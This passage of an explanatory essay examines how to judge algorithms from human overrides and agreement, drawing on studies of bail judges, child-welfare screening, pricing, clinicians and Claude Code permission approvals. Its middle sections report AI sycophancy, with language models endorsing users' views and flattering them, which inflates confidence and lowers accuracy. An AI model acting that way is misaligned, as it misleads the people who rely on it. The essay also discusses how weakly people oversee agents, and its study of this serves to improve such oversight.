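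De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been and found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score on the screen was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers had heard the call and could read the records, so they had information that the faulty score left out. A general dislike of algorithms would not explain why they overrode wrong scores more often than right ones.

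This study compares the workers' decisions with the score the model should have shown, not with what later happened to the children. Most of the scoring errors were also small. The study therefore shows that workers could often spot a faulty score, but not that they judged risk better than a working model. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that a worker may trust the score as a measure of risk and still decide against it, because the decision also depends on resources, recent investigations and the details of the call.

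### Bail judges and the missing outcomes

Researchers who study bail call selective verification the selective labels problem. A judge who overrides the machine's advice will find out whether this was a mistake if the defendant is released, but not if the defendant is detained.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial. It recommended release in about 84% of cases and detention in the rest. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall. Roughly half of the overrides were therefore detentions, which normally leave no outcome to check.

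An analyst can't safely assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score. Suppose 100 defendants have the same low score. A judge releases 80 of them, and 8 commit misconduct, a rate of 10%. The judge detains the other 20 for reasons that are not in the data, such as threats to a witness, and 6 of them would have committed misconduct if released. The algorithm would have released all 100, with a misconduct rate of 14%. An analyst who assumed 10% would overrate the algorithm and miss that the judge had detained a riskier group.

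*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden reasons leads to misleading evaluations. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes an even harder case, in which experts always make the same decision about some kind of person, such as detaining them, and the data contain no outcomes for anyone like that. When the judge knows more than the data show, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can only narrow the range of possible answers without further assumptions.

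In the bail data that range is too wide to be useful. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm is 0% if every detained defendant would have committed misconduct and 98% if none would have.

### What chance assignment adds

Angelova and colleagues narrowed the range by using the court's schedule. Judges worked rotating shifts, so people arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random (quasi-random assignment). Differences between judges' results therefore come from the judges and not from the defendants they saw.

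The most lenient judges then provide much of the missing information. A judge who releases 95% of defendants leaves only 5% of outcomes unknown, and because her defendants resemble other judges' defendants, the researchers can also use her results to estimate how people detained by stricter judges would have behaved. They plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against the share that judge released, then extended the best-fitting line to a release rate of 100%. From this they estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released.

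They repeated the calculation for defendants below each of a series of risk scores, to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate if it released only those people. They could then compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, an approach that builds on work by Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018). Using the same release rate matters because a judge may rank defendants by risk just as the algorithm does and override it only to release more of them. Such a judge would do exactly as well as the algorithm in this comparison, however many recommendations she overrode.

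An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random, though this figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. If 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct had everyone been released, then only about 9% of the detained ones would have. That would mean the judges detained people who were, on average, less risky than those they released. However, so few defendants were detained that the 9% could easily be off by more than 10 percentage points.

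The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, but they did not override it noticeably more or less often than their colleagues. They also used the information the algorithm used in much the same way, but seem to have differed in how they used information it lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

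The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After a defendant in another case was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable change in misconduct rates. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, treats the evidence on how better judges use information as suggestive, because the sample of judges is small.

These results assume that the line stays accurate at release rates few judges reach, and that judges are trying to prevent misconduct, as the law requires. When the researchers extended the line only to the most lenient judge's release rate, and assumed the best case for judges beyond that rate, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or the social cost of each offence.

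Most of these judges' overrides are therefore not evidence that the algorithm is poor. The best judges' overrides do show that it misses something, but an outsider who saw only how often each judge overrode it could not have identified those judges.

### Random audits

An organization that can choose which outcomes to check can avoid many of these assumptions. In the clinic with 1,000 patients, the doctor has no results for the 100 patients whom the machine flagged and she would send home. Suppose the hospital picks 25 of them at random for a biopsy. On average, the machine will have been right in 9 of these cases and the doctor in 16. Each patient in the audit represents four patients, so the estimates for all 100 are 36 and 64.

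With the 160 disagreements she had already verified added in, the machine was right in 180 cases and she was right in 80. That difference of 100 in 1,000 patients is the 10-point gap in accuracy. Chance in choosing the 25 could shift the difference by about 35 patients either way, but the machine would still be more accurate.

The audit leaves out the hundreds of patients whom both the doctor and the machine would send home, because agreements don't affect the comparison. Leaving them out makes the audit easier to justify, since the only extra biopsies are for patients the machine flagged, more than a third of whom have cancer. For less dangerous conditions, the hospital could follow up a random sample of patients instead. Audits are harder for courts, because few would release randomly chosen defendants whom a judge considers dangerous.

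A company can also test overrides by blocking some of them at random. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, did this at Zalando, a large European online fashion shop. An algorithm sets the discount on each product, and managers who specialize in a category can replace it with a larger one. These managers may spot a trend before it appears in the sales data. However, they set the same discount for every country, while the algorithm can adapt it to each market.

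The first experiment covered 32,000 products in 12 countries. It included only overrides expected to do badly based on the company's forecasts of profit margins, and blocking these raised profits. The second covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked overrides regardless of their expected quality. Revenue fell, and profits did not change significantly.

The overrides behind that average varied widely in quality. Overrides forecast to do well increased profits. Blocking those forecast to do badly also seemed to raise profits, but that effect was not statistically significant. Huelden and colleagues conclude that the company could earn more by blocking only the overrides with poor forecasts and letting its managers make the rest.

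## What consistent agreement shows about the machine

If doctors' final decisions at a hospital match a machine's recommendations 97% of the time, the machine may still be poor, because doctors may not object to a poor machine. They may give way even when their own judgment differs, and after years with a machine they may start to judge as it does. Some users approve recommendations without examining them, and some AI systems fit their answers to the user's opinion. Any of these can produce near-perfect agreement.

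### How deference hides a poor machine

If the doctor never abandons a view that she and the machine shared from the start, then

final agreement = initial agreement + deference rate × (1 − initial agreement)

The deference rate is the share of initial disagreements in which she gives way, which is the switch fraction under another name. Suppose she is right in 80% of cases, her errors and the machine's are independent, and she gives way in 90% of disagreements, whether or not she is right. With two possible answers per case, a good machine and a poor one would leave these records:

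| | Machine right 90% of the time | Machine right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agreement | 74% | 56% |
| Cases in which she gives way | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| Final agreement | 97.4% | 95.6% |
| Final decisions that are right | 89% | 62% |

The machines differ by 18 percentage points in initial agreement but by only 1.8 points in final agreement, because one in ten initial disagreements remains at the end. With the poor machine, she makes far more mistakes than she would alone, but this barely shows in the final record.

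Someone who knew her deference rate exactly would need about 1,100 final decisions to tell the two machines apart 95% of the time, compared with about 70 first judgments. In practice nobody knows the rate. If she deferred to the poor machine in 94% of disagreements instead of 90%, her final agreement would be 97.4% with both machines.

The manager assumed that doctors would object to a poor machine. This doctor objects to a wrong recommendation only if she has judged the case correctly herself (80% of the time) and then keeps to her judgment (10% of those times), so she objects to 8% of the machine's mistakes. Researchers call it automation bias when wrong advice leads people into mistakes they would not have made alone. Here that happens in 7% of all cases with the good machine and 29% with the poor one.

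Final agreement of 97.4% is a sign of deference or shared mistakes. Even a perfect machine would match only 80% of her first judgments. If she and the machine share no mistakes, she must defer to it in at least 87% of their disagreements to reach 97.4%.

People often defer much less than this. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 35% of the time. At that rate, the doctor would end up agreeing with the good machine 83% of the time and with the poor one 71% of the time. The hospital could easily notice that gap, so it would miss a poor machine in the final record only if the doctor deferred heavily.

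### When the user starts to judge like the machine

A doctor's first judgments can show that a machine is poor, as long as the machine hasn't influenced them. *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of three sessions each. Participants estimated companies' credit ratings, saw advice from an AI that was more accurate than they were, and could then revise their estimates. Over time, their first estimates grew more similar to the AI's advice.

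*The Confidence Equation*, the Journal of Management Studies' summary of the work, reports that participants saw how accurate they and the AI had been, and became more accurate from session to session. They never deferred completely, and most settled between their own first estimate and the AI's. When the two estimates were further apart, participants were more likely to revise theirs but moved a smaller share of the way toward the AI's.

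This convergence was probably useful learning, since the AI was better at the task. But participants received both advice and feedback, so the studies can't show which changed their first estimates. A doctor who sees many recommendations but few laboratory results to check them against could learn to predict the AI's recommendations instead of the disease.

Suppose the doctor has come to judge half of her cases exactly as the poor machine does and still judges the other half independently. Her first judgments will match its recommendations 78% of the time, which is more often than an independent doctor would match the good machine (74%). Her own accuracy will have fallen to 70%, but if she still believed it was 80%, the agreement formula would lead her to estimate the machine's accuracy at 97% instead of 60%.

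The hospital could check for this by asking a colleague who has never used the machine to judge the same scans. If the colleague is right 80% of the time and makes errors independently of the machine's, they will agree with the poor machine in only 56% of cases. Comparing the doctor's current rate of agreement with her rate in her first month is less informative, because a rise could also mean that she has got better at reading scans.

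Other sources of evidence may slow the convergence. When Lee and colleagues gave participants additional information, such as the company's rating from the year before, their first estimates were less similar to the AI's advice. But participants followed the advice more readily if the additional information agreed with it.

The machine's judgments can also move towards the user's. One version of the AI in the credit studies learned from participants' patterns of judgment. A hospital could cause this by accident if it retrained its machine on doctors' final decisions, many of which came from the machine. Measuring the machine's accuracy against those decisions would also be misleading, since the poor machine in the example would score 95.6%.

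### Machines that agree with their users

A machine that reads scans without knowing the doctor's opinion can't fit its answer to it, but a chatbot can if the doctor mentions that a spot on the scan looks harmless to her. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for an AI model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate agreement highly.

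*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the advice of 11 language models with human advice. The models endorsed what the user had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did. In online forum posts where readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people, who read or discussed advice about a personal conflict. Participants trusted a sycophantic model more than one that challenged them and were more willing to use it again. They also rated its answers higher, by 9% in two of the experiments, according to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). These conflicts had no established right answers, so some participants may simply have found the supportive advice wiser.

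Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also measured accuracy. They tested GPT-5.4-mini with different standing instructions. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, one to be mildly agreeable and one to be strongly agreeable, while a default version had no such instructions. In one test, a simulated user kept challenging the model's answers to factual questions. The accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the strongly agreeable one 8.7%.

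About 200 people then discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and another 198 used one for feedback on their emails. They found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the default. A company that chose among these versions by user satisfaction would therefore have rejected the most accurate one. Ratings of the two agreeable versions did not differ significantly from those of the default, which already agreed with users' stated opinions 72% of the time on one benchmark. With only about 50 people per version in each study, the studies could have missed small differences.

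Agreement from a sycophantic machine can make a user much too confident. If a doctor is 80% sure of a diagnosis and believes a chatbot is independent and 90% accurate, its agreement should raise her confidence to 97%. If the chatbot would have agreed with anything she suggested, she is still right only 80% of the time.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that this can happen to someone who follows Bayes' rule perfectly. In its model, a user tells an AI her hypothesis, and the AI gives her examples that fit it instead of examples drawn from the world. She treats each example as independent evidence and grows surer of her hypothesis. But the average probability that many such users give each hypothesis doesn't change, so as a group they get no closer to the truth.

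In one experiment, 557 people had to find the rule behind sets of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses "each number is two more than the last" can't learn from 8-10-12 that the guess is wrong, because 8-10-12 fits both the guess and the rule. When the AI drew its examples from a random list of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. Only 8.4% did when it was told to choose examples that fitted their guess, and 5.9% when it was GPT-5.1 with no instructions about which examples to choose. The unmodified model also raised people's confidence about as much as explicitly sycophantic instructions did.

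Some users lose trust in an AI when they notice that it flatters them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines online discussions of ChatGPT and reports that about 1.3% of them described this loss of trust. Some of these users had concluded that praise from a model that approves of everything is meaningless. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), some participants compared an agreeable AI to a "yes man", while another considered its agreement justified.

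Experience with AI may help people discount flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that AI advice made people's choices converge even though the AI was sycophantic. Its explanation is that sycophancy weakens convergence only when it exceeds what users are used to or when they are naive about it. Consistent with this, choices converged less among people who used AI less often.

A doctor can test a chatbot by describing the same patient in two separate conversations, writing as if in favour of a biopsy in one and against it in the other. If the chatbot agrees both times, its agreement is not evidence for either view. Naveed and Fain used a similar test. They gave a model two accounts of one quarrel, one from each side, and counted how often it cleared both narrators. For real decisions, the doctor should ask for a recommendation without revealing her opinion.

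### Approving by habit

An AI agent carries out tasks, for example by running commands on a programmer's computer. The user may be asked to approve or reject each command, so every approval counts as a final agreement. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, worked this way by default. Anthropic then made an automated check of each command the default for new sessions on several subscription plans.

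Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests but reject 39% of its plans for whole tasks. They may look at plans more carefully, or they may have more preferences about plans than about single commands. Most commands are probably safe, so users could approve 97% of requests whether they checked carefully or not at all.

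To find out which it was, the company had an outside firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. At one point in each session, the text of a request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

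If users approve 97% of safe commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, an approval is only 1.12 times as likely for a safe command as for a dangerous one, so it is almost no evidence of safety. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Anthropic published the figures to justify the switch to an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people check badly.

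Users also hand over more control as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Some of this increase may come from people adjusting the settings to their taste, and people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session.

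Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but the rate per turn doesn't measure how closely people watch. A new user can reject a command when asked to approve it, while a user who has turned approvals off has to interrupt the agent. A turn without approvals can also contain many more commands, so interrupting 9% of turns might mean fewer objections per command than before. People also interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive.

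### When less checking is reasonable

Checking takes time, so a user who has seen a machine do well has good reason to check it less. Suppose checking an action takes one minute and catches half of all mistakes, and a mistake that slips through takes an hour to repair. Checking then saves time only if more than one action in 30 is wrong. If a mistake would take 100 hours to repair, checking saves time if more than one action in 3,000 is wrong. The same good record can therefore justify skipping checks on small edits but not on commands that might delete a customer's data.

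Anthropic has some evidence that less intervention can accompany better results. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The employees may have intervened less because the agent had improved. The company collected these figures on its own staff and product, but unlike an approval rate, they include a measure of success.

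How much trust a good record justifies depends on how well the user checked the agent's actions. Suppose a programmer has reviewed 200 actions and found no mistakes. If she would have noticed every mistake, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of the agent's actions are wrong. If she notices only 13.6% of mistakes, as the testers did, she can only be 95% confident that fewer than 11% are wrong. Actions she approves without checking provide no further evidence of the agent's reliability.

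A user can therefore reasonably stop checking after a good record, but other people can still be wrong to treat her later approvals as new evidence. If she approved 10,000 actions but examined only the first 200, her manager has evidence from 200 actions.

### Recording a first judgment

The most direct way to separate deference from real agreement is to record the user's judgment before showing the recommendation. Some researchers also hoped this would make people think for themselves and accept wrong advice less often. Spillner and colleagues tested this with 298 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. About half saw the AI's prediction immediately, and the rest had to give their own answer first.

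Giving an answer first raised people's odds of accepting wrong advice by almost 60%. The researchers suggest that participants who had already put effort into their own answer were more open to the AI's suggestion. Their final accuracy averaged 73%, the same as the AI's alone.

In earlier studies, people who gave a first judgment had relied less on the AI. Spillner and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which giving a first answer reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did. In another, by Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists who recorded a first judgment agreed with the AI less often. The new result rests on only four wrong predictions, the same four for every participant, and nobody faced real consequences. It still shows that asking for a first judgment doesn't always reduce over-reliance, but the effect may well be different for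 experts who read scans.

A first judgment can help measure deference whether or not it protects the user, because without one nobody can directly observe how often she switches. Spillner and colleagues suggest using first judgments to study how people's intuitions complement an AI, and perhaps showing the recommendation immediately in everyday use. But if asking for a first judgment makes people more willing to switch, the measurement will overstate how much they defer when they see the advice immediately.

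A hospital could collect first judgments for only a sample of patients. In the deference example, about 70 would usually be enough to distinguish the good machine from the poor one, so a doctor who recorded one for a random tenth of her patients would have enough after about 700 patients. But if she enters a quick guess because she will see the recommendation a moment later, she will agree less often with any machine that is better than chance, and a good machine will look worse than it is.

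### Measuring influence beyond agreement

With first judgments on file, researchers can measure how much the machine changed people's decisions. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, propose an influence index:

influence index = agreement of final decisions with the AI − agreement of first judgments with the AI

Both agreement scores are adjusted for chance, so 0 is the level two unrelated judges would reach by luck and 1 is perfect agreement. An index of 0 means the AI's advice brought users no closer to its answers. The index can be calculated without knowing the right answers.

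They applied this and other measures to four medical studies, which by their count covered 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. In every study, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final diagnosis.

| Type of case | Final agreement | Cases in which clinicians switched to the AI's answer | Influence index | Agreed answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
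| X-rays of the spine | 72% | 19% | 0.27 | 4% |
| MRI scans of the knee | 71% | 3% | 0.00 | 9% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 79% | 10% | 0.18 | 27% |
| Endoscopy videos | 81% | 7% | 0.13 | 11% |

Final agreement with the AI was almost the same for X-rays and MRI scans. Based on the published figures, initial agreement was about 58% for X-rays, and the AI's advice raised it by 14 points. For MRI scans, initial agreement was already about 71%, and the few switches towards the AI were cancelled out by switches away from it. Someone who saw only the final decisions would have thought the two groups relied on the AI equally.

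Agreement was also a poor guide to accuracy. Clinicians agreed with the AI more often on heart tracings than on X-rays, yet more than a quarter of the answers they agreed on were wrong for heart tracings, compared with 4% for X-rays. This was partly because the tracings were hard for these clinicians, whose first diagnoses were right only 56% of the time.

Campagner and colleagues also compared two kinds of mistake. They measured automation bias by comparing the odds that wrong advice spoils a correct first judgment with the odds that the clinician resists it. The ratio was 0.19 over all four studies, so clinicians mostly resisted. The opposite problem, which they call "self-anchoring bias", is sticking to a mistake when the AI has given the right answer. The comparable ratio was 2.00 overall and 6.94 for MRI scans. These clinicians would usually have done better to listen to the AI more,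 so it is not safe to assume that professionals who agree with a machine are deferring heavily to it.

The data come from online questionnaires, mostly with simulated AI systems whose accuracy the researchers had set. These data can't show how clinicians behave after years with the same machine. The X-ray study, which had the highest influence index, included only seven orthopaedists and 12 images.

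A machine can have a high influence index even when its influence is bad. In the deference example, if both answers are equally common, the index is 0.47 for the good machine and 0.79 for the poor one. The poor machine scores higher because it initially disagrees with the doctor more often, so she has more opportunities to defer to it. A hospital can use the index to tell whether its final agreement rate is largely due to the machine's influence, but it still needs outcomes or independent first judgments to judge the machine.

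Campagner and colleagues' measure of appropriate reliance does use the right answers, counting the cases in which users accept correct advice or reject wrong advice. If user and AI agree from the start and are both right, the case counts only if the user's confidence rises. Oddly, this means that when the AI agrees with a doctor who is already completely sure of a correct diagnosis, the case doesn't count, because her confidence can't rise any further.

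### Planting cases with known answers

A hospital can test the manager's assumption by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones and counting how many the doctor rejects, much as Anthropic's study did with dangerous commands. The doctor in the deference example would reject 8% of them, while an equally skilled doctor who never deferred would reject 80%. Ten planted cases would usually be enough to distinguish them. If a doctor rejects hardly any, her agreement with the machine is almost no evidence of its quality.

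This tests the doctor, but the hospital can also test the machine by inserting old scans with known results and leaving the machine's recommendations unchanged. On 50 such scans, the good machine would be right about 45 times and the poor one about 30 times. But scans with known results may not be typical of all patients because of selective verification, a problem that random audits avoid.

Planted mistakes also have to resemble real ones. The commands in Anthropic's study were clearly dangerous, so people might miss even more of the subtle mistakes an agent could make. If the planted cases shared an obvious flaw or arrived at predictable times, doctors would learn to spot the test instead of the mistakes. The hospital must also make sure no wrong recommendation reaches a real patient, which is easiest if the planted cases are old scans.

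The testers' rejection rate fell by more than two thirds between the start of a session and the 50th request. If doctors tire in the same way, a hospital that planted its cases only in the morning would overestimate how carefully they check recommendations in the afternoon.
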